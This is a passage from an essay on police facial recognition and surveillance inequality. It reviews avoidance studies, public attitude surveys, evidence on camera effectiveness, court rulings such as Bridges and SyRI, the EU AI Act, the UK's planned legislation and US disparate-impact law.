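The design depends on a second comparison, between institutions that have to keep records on people, such as hospitals, banks, schools and employers, and those that mostly don't, such as churches and volunteer groups. If people with police contact were simply less inclined to join anything, they should be missing from both.

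| Outcome | Odds ratio, any contact against none | Matched people: without contact, with contact | Odds ratio when a person's own contact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went without medical care they needed | 1.31 | 28%, 32% | 1.48 |
| Had no bank account | 1.19 | 30%, 41% | 1.90 |
| Neither studying nor working | 1.31 | 13%, 16% | 1.41 (work only) |
| Did no volunteering | 0.91 | 75%, 75% | 0.92 |
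| In no religious group | 1.08 | 82%, 84% | 1.07 |

(The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. In the last two columns, "contact" means arrest, conviction or prison.)

An odds ratio of 1.31 would raise a 22 per cent chance of going without care to about 27 per cent. The middle column is based on pairs of people who, judging by everything else in the survey, were equally likely to have had contact. The last column is based on changes in the same people over time, so stable traits such as a reckless temperament can't explain the result.

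People whom police had stopped but not arrested were also more likely to go without medical care (odds ratio 1.33). They were no less likely to have a bank account, and the link between a stop and being out of school and work could be due to chance. For surveillance that mostly leads to brief stops, the evidence therefore supports a link only with going without medical care.

The pattern fits avoidance, but the comparison doesn't show why people stayed away. Employers turn away people with criminal records, which would produce the same result for work. But Brayne points out that doctors don't refuse such patients, and that only fraud-related convictions can stop someone from opening a current account. A change in a person's life could also explain the pattern, and this is harder to rule out. For example, a man who starts drinking may lose his job, close his account and get arrested in the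 same year. Brayne repeated the analysis for people with different levels of drug and alcohol use and found much the same pattern.

The comparison with churches is clever but imperfect, because attending church is free and a clinic may send a bill. If fines and legal costs leave people poorer, they might stop seeing a doctor but keep going to church for reasons unrelated to records.

If police contact is unequal, avoidance on this scale would widen inequality even if contact had the same effect on every race, since medical care, savings and steady work all help people get on. *Race, space, and surveillance* (Remster and Kramer, 2018) used the same large survey and found that avoidance was not specific to men of colour. According to a summary by The Society Pages, people of every racial group who had contact with the justice system were less likely to get medical care and use banks.

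If the effect on each person is similar, the inequality comes from how many people in each group the police stop or arrest. In Brayne's sample, Black respondents had 24 per cent higher odds of having been arrested than white respondents with similar backgrounds and self-reported behaviour, but no higher odds of police contact overall. National figures on stops show wider gaps.

Remster and Kramer also found more activism among people with police contact, so scrutiny can make people more outspoken as well as more wary. Both reactions differ from the obedience Foucault described, because unlike a prisoner, someone who distrusts a hospital's records can stay away.

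Fear also affects people the authorities have no reason to pursue. Asad, Baer and Bositis report that Latinos in the United States who worry about deportation avoid record-keeping institutions whatever their citizenship status. A citizen may live with a parent or husband who could be deported.

These studies concern police, courts and immigration control, and much of their data is from before facial recognition was common. The evidence on cameras is mostly about what people say they would do. In 2019, for example, some Londoners told the London Policing Ethics Panel that they would avoid events with live facial recognition, but they may not all do so.

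### What the public accepts

Most people in Britain accept police facial recognition for at least some purposes, and more accept it when the purpose is serious. In the panel's survey, 57 per cent of Londoners found police use of live facial recognition acceptable, rising to 83 per cent when it was used to search for serious offenders. A British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a large majority saw benefits in police use, but Black and Asian people were more concerned about it than the public as a whole.

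The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) draws on a government-commissioned, representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, which asked how acceptable they found different uses of facial recognition and what worried them about each. The Home Office also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups and a consultation that closed in February 2026. It concluded that the public supports a specific law on the technology but disagrees about what it should contain. People who support a law may want more facial recognition or less.

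A representative survey measures the majority's view well but includes too few of the people most exposed to surveillance to measure their views precisely. With 3,920 respondents, the margin of error for the whole population is less than two percentage points. About 4 per cent of people in England and Wales are Black, so unless the researchers interviewed extra Black people, only about 160 respondents would be Black. The margin for that group would be about eight points, and for young Black men it would be far wider. This is a good reason to hold a separate dialogue, where people can explain what a stop was like, although a dialogue can't show how common their views are.

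Approval also doesn't show that a system is fair. Suppose Black people make up 4 per cent of respondents, and 30 per cent of them approve of the cameras, compared with 80 per cent of everyone else. Overall approval is 78 per cent, only two points lower than if Black people had approved at the same rate as the rest. Respondents can also judge only what they know about. Most don't know where the cameras go or whom the police put on the list, and before December 2025 they could not have known about the racial bias in the national search tool. People can approve of catching murderers without approving of how the police choose whom to scan.

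Disapproval does not show that a system is unfair either, since people may dislike a system that treats everyone alike. The most useful survey would be of people whom police have often scanned and stopped. Because they know the harm scrutiny can do, their support would be a much better defence of the cameras than support from people who have never met an officer after an alert.

### Who gains from the cameras

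Cameras do seem to reduce some crime. A 2019 review by Eric Piza and colleagues pooled evaluations of street and car park cameras from four decades and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras relative to comparison areas. If a camera area went from A₁ crimes to A₂, and a similar area without cameras went from B₁ to B₂, the relative change is:

(A₂ / A₁) ÷ (B₂ / B₁) − 1

If crimes fell from 1,000 to 783 in an area with cameras and from 1,000 to 900 in a neighbouring area without them, the first area would show a fall of 13 per cent, because 783 is 13 per cent below the 900 crimes expected without cameras.

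The effect was largest in car parks, and the review found no significant reduction in violent crime. Schemes where staff watched the screens did better than schemes that only recorded. That counts against the idea that people behave well merely because somebody might be watching, though staffed schemes may also get officers to the scene faster.

Most of these evaluations were not randomised trials. Councils tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, and crime often falls after such a year anyway. A well-chosen comparison area reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

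The review concerned ordinary cameras. For live facial recognition, the main evidence of benefit is the number of arrests, including those of people involved in violence against women and girls. These arrests may prevent further violence, and people who object to the cameras should take that into account. But some of those arrested would have been caught later without the cameras, and the number of arrests doesn't measure how many crimes were prevented.

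The best argument for putting cameras in poor districts is that people there suffer most from crime. Suppose a poor district has 100 crimes a year for every 1,000 residents and a rich one has 50. If cameras cut crime by 13 per cent in both, they prevent 13 crimes per 1,000 people in the poor district and six or seven in the rich one. Spreading the cameras evenly across London would look fairer but leave more poor people burgled or robbed.

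This justifies more cameras in the district, but the residents who benefit aren't necessarily the ones who are watched. The operators Norris and Armstrong observed mostly watched young men. Crime fell most clearly in car parks, which mainly helps car owners. Young men are often victims of street violence and would benefit greatly if cameras prevented it, but the 2019 review found no significant effect there.

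Facial recognition may change this if it takes violent offenders off the street. But theft and related offences are the most common reason for arrests at the London cameras, so shops get much of the benefit. Shop workers who no longer face the same thief every week also benefit, and they may live nearby.

The harms are also far more concentrated than the benefits. Thousands of people might each face a slightly lower risk of theft, while one person spends six months in jail for a crime committed in another state. Compensation can make up for part of that harm, as it did for Williams, but only after somebody discovers and proves the mistake. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families went into debt years before the government accepted that they had been wronged.

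To find out whether the exchange is fair, researchers would need to measure how much the cameras reduce crime against each group in a given place and how often police there stop members of that group wrongly or needlessly. Police could collect the second figure by recording every stop that follows an alert, including those made by mistake.

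## What courts and legislators have treated as the wrong

Most law on surveillance protects privacy, a right that each person holds separately. Graham and Wood thought this protection inadequate against a widening gap between groups. They proposed strong regulation based on "the mutual transparency of state and individual", an idea they took from the American writer David Brin, who thought citizens should be able to watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them. For London's cameras, this might mean that police publish the make-up of every watchlist and the result of every stop.

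Graham and Wood didn't expect governments to adopt the idea, because security had become the priority after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and privatised services depended on monitoring their customers. A regulator's authority also ends at the border, but the software may come from a supplier on another continent.

Another weakness of transparency is that people differ in their power to act on what they learn. If a man and a police officer can read each other's records, the officer can arrest the man, but the man can only complain. He needs someone with power over the police, in practice a court or a regulator, to act on what he finds.

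### Two successful challenges in 2020

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, came across South Wales Police's live facial recognition in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017, and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. The High Court rejected his claim, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

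He relied partly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state may interfere with that right only if the interference is proportionate and follows rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges found that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to list and where to put the cameras. The policy let officers list anyone about whom "intelligence is required", which might be almost anyone, and set no criteria for camera locations.

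Bridges lost on proportionality, and the court's reasoning supports Graham and Wood. He argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible and carried no more weight because many people were scanned. By that reasoning, the interference with privacy would be equally small whether police scanned 100,000 people from across Cardiff or 100,000 from one ethnic group.

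The part of the ruling about groups rested on equality law. The public sector equality duty requires British public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never checked whether their software was biased. They said they had seen no evidence of bias and that officers reviewed every match. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal the software's training data. The judges held that the force still had to make its own enquiries, and that an officer's review was no substitute.

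The judges didn't find that the software was biased. The equality duty covers what a public body must consider, so a police force can meet it and still use a system that affects groups unequally. Because of the ruling, police now rely on the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 tests to show that they have met the duty, as Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues explain in a commentary on the later London case.

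In February 2020 a court in The Hague had gone further, using privacy law alone, in its ruling on SyRI. This Dutch government system linked records on matters such as tax, benefits, work and housing, compared them with a risk model, and reported people who seemed worth investigating for fraud. The state kept the model secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it, and did not automatically tell people it had used their data.

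The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The state had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which the judges didn't consider unlawful in itself. But they worried that the model might link fraud to poverty or a migrant background, and they couldn't tell whether the safeguards prevented this without seeing the model.

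The SyRI ruling is good evidence against the strongest version of Graham and Wood's claim, because the judges used an individual right to stop a system partly over what it might do to poor and migrant districts. They also objected to secrecy, much as Graham and Wood had. But the ruling applied to only one law, and Rotterdam kept scoring welfare recipients with its own model until the following year.

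### The challenge to London's cameras

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, based their case on the part of Bridges about discretion. They argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy of September 2024 still left officers too free to decide why, where and against whom to use live facial recognition. They lost, and the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), explains why.

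The judges found that the policy's rules on where police could use the cameras and whom they could list were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants objected most to the rule that lets police identify a hotspot from "operational experience". The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge rather than an officer's hunch.

In English law, a decision is arbitrary if it rests on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". An officer acts arbitrarily under this test if he sends a van to a district because he dislikes the people there, but a clear, published rule is not arbitrary even if it sends most of the vans to the same few districts year after year.

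The claimants said that the policy might lead police to put cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. But the judges said their lawyers "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, and the claimants did not rely on the equality duty. The judges accepted that a policy which authorised discriminatory decisions could be unlawful, but saw no evidence that this one was. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls the omission a missed opportunity. Under the policy, officers "should consider" whether a deployment is likely to affect particular protected groups. Page thinks this falls well short of preventing discrimination in the choice of locations.

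Other evidence about sorting also fell outside the case. The question was whether the policy was lawful, so the judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras could cover and how well they worked. They agreed that two watchlists of the same size were hard to explain as coincidence, but whether the police had reused a list was a question about practice, not policy. They also noted that the policy doesn't require people on a watchlist to have any connection with the place where police use that list.

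Nobody properly asked the court to decide whether London's cameras treat groups equally, so the judgment doesn't establish that they do. It is also weak evidence that privacy law can't address inequality, since different arguments might have required the court to rule on it. Thompson has said he will appeal, according to Page. The force had already paid him an undisclosed sum to settle his claim over the stop itself, Oswald and colleagues report.

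Deleting data also makes inequality harder to prove. Oswald and colleagues point out that police routinely delete each watchlist after using it, so no independent researcher can examine who was on it or whom the cameras missed.

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of sorting outright. Its main prohibitions in this area cover:

- social scoring, if a score based on people's behaviour or personal traits leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did;
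- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work;
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places, such as live facial recognition, with exceptions.

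Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass its own law allowing this. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, in advance unless the case is urgent, and police must assess which groups the use is likely to affect.

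The list of crimes includes murder, rape and armed robbery but not ordinary theft, so London's watchlists would be unlawful in Paris or Berlin. The rule would not necessarily have protected Thompson, because his brother was accused of grievous bodily injury, which is on the list.

The Act's ban on predicting crime covers only predictions about people, so it generally doesn't apply to forecasts of where burglaries will happen, like PredPol's. Software may still support an officer's assessment of a person if the assessment rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a points formula like the one the Los Angeles police used might not count as AI, despite its built-in feedback loop.

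These bans have applied since February 2025. Separate duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include retrospective facial recognition and many systems used in policing, border control and public benefits. Suppliers must check their training data for bias, and people must be able to oversee the systems. The Act also lets suppliers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to find and correct bias. This partly resolves the conflict between protecting people's data and measuring how a system treats them.

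The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for uses such as policing and benefits until December 2027 at the latest. Under the original timetable, public authorities with older systems already had until 2030 to comply. The bans on the most extreme uses therefore came years before the duties on systems officials use every day.

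### The British government's plan

Britain has no law specifically on police facial recognition, but the government opened a consultation on one in December 2025. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agreed with the government that the existing rules give neither the police nor the public enough confidence. The consultation drew 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

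On 4 November 2026 the government promised new legislation for England and Wales. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the legislation will cover the police and other public bodies, and create an independent oversight body to replace and extend several existing roles. The accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), adds that the new body could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Suppliers' technology would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code would set standards for the police, and a separate one would cover shops and other businesses.

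The law would also allow facial recognition only when officers "believe wanted people could be present in an area". This condition may exclude very little, though it appears to answer Bridges. Oswald and colleagues cite evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission that a deployment in London identified, on average, 0.06 per cent of the people on the watchlist, or about ten people on a list of 17,000. If police use a list that long, they can reasonably believe that somebody on it will walk past almost anywhere in London. The condition would exclude much more if it applied to each name on the list.

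It is also unclear how the condition would apply to people who aren't wanted. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or registration rules. The other 79 stops did not lead to such an arrest, though checking on sex offenders may still be worthwhile. The condition also doesn't fit phone scans, which begin with a person an officer has already met. In the Metropolitan Police's six-month trial, officers can compare that person with about a million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), a news digest.

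William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies and supports the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether each technology is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, had not reached Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that MPs would examine police technology, including concerns about bias in facial recognition.

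Earlier, in January 2026, the Liberal Democrat Baroness Doocey proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that, until both Houses approved a code, would have barred live facial recognition at protests on which police had imposed conditions (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. In October 2026, Immigration Enforcement set rules for its own deployments, with safeguards for watchlists and accuracy thresholds (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). A lawful resident who resembles someone on an immigration watchlist could then be stopped as Thompson was.

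### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it hurts one group much more than another without good reason, even if nobody meant it to. The doctrine directly addresses unequal treatment of groups, which is close to what Graham and Wood thought privacy law lacked.

Disparate-impact law has never worked well against the police. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination. Justice Department regulations barred recipients of federal money, including most police departments, from practices with a disparate impact, but in 2001 the court ruled that individuals could not sue to enforce them. Only the government could, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department repealed the regulations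 that December.

Under federal law, an American who objects that cameras are concentrated in Black neighbourhoods has to prove that officials intended to discriminate. A feedback loop like the one in Ensign and colleagues' model would be very hard to challenge this way, because it can arise without such intent. Disparate-impact claims are still allowed in some other areas, such as employment and housing, and under some state laws.

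Consumer law has also sometimes addressed harm to groups. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, alleging that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches that affected some groups more than others.

The clearest limits are local. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and other cities followed. Some cities are now rejecting number plate cameras too. In November 2026 Bath, in Maine, voted 8–1 to ban them before it had any, and Ventura, in California, voted 5–2 to end its contract for 23 Flock cameras, Crow's Nest reports. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams is narrower. It bars the city's police from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up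 that follows directly from one.

### Which decisions the law reaches

The table sets each measure against the four points at which officials and software allocate scrutiny.

| Measure | Placing | Listing | Matching | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Police need clear criteria | Police need clear criteria | Police must check for bias | Officers' review can't replace a bias check |
| SyRI | Judges noted use in poor districts | – | Secret model unlawful | – |
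| Thompson and Carlo | London's criteria clear enough | London's criteria clear enough | Test results not challenged | Conduct of stops not examined |
| EU AI Act | Approval for each live use | Live searches limited to serious purposes | Bias checks, on a later timetable | No harmful legal decision from a live match alone |
| UK plan | Only where wanted people may be | Left to the law and code | Independent bias tests | Left to the law and code |
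| US federal law | Intentional discrimination only | Intentional discrimination only | Intentional discrimination only | Intentional discrimination only |
| Detroit settlement | – | – | – | Independent evidence before arrest |

Protections against inequality are most specific for matching, probably because it is the easiest part to test. A laboratory can report error rates for each group, and a judge or minister can ask for them. For placing and listing, the European rules mostly require officials to have clear criteria and permission. None limits how unequal the results may be or requires police to publish the ethnicity of the people they scan and list.

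People have the least protection when an officer acts. Ordinary law forbids officers to treat people differently because of race, but someone who suspects this has happened needs to know how the officer treated others, and can't find out if the stops weren't recorded. A log of stops would help only if it included each person's ethnicity and how long the stop lasted.

### Regulate or ban

People who want to regulate the technology argue that it finds dangerous offenders and that its worst uses can be separated from its best. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports police use that is lawful, proportionate and transparent. Gikay (2026) proposes stricter authorisation for riskier searches of databases that police don't own, and a single place to complain and seek redress. Liberty, a civil liberties group, wants a short list of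 permitted purposes and independent approval, modelled on the EU's Act.

The Home Office cites a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police reported that crime fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. Without a comparison area, no one can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. The stronger argument for regulation is that a ban would leave decisions about whom to suspect to officers and camera operators, whose choices were very unequal when Norris and Armstrong observed them.

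Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues that facial recognition should be prohibited in most cases. One reason to agree is that permitted uses tend to grow, as they did in Transport for London's station trial. Another is that regulators depend on police records to check lists and thresholds, and some forces, such as Essex, don't normally record the ethnic make-up of their watchlists.

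A ban on facial recognition is easier to enforce against camera vans, which anyone can see in the street, than against searches on an office computer. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had both restricted the technology, had asked other police forces to run searches for them.

The case for a ban is strongest where people can't find out that a system has harmed them and officials can't show that it works, as with predicting crime from a profile alone. It is weaker when police are searching for a named murder suspect, the watchlist is short and a court can review the arrest. London's hotspot deployments are between these two cases. Police can point to hundreds of arrests, but they scan thousands of people for each one and can't give the ethnic breakdown of those scanned. Regulation could make them measure it, and a government that intends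 to keep the cameras has good reason to require this before tripling the number of vans.
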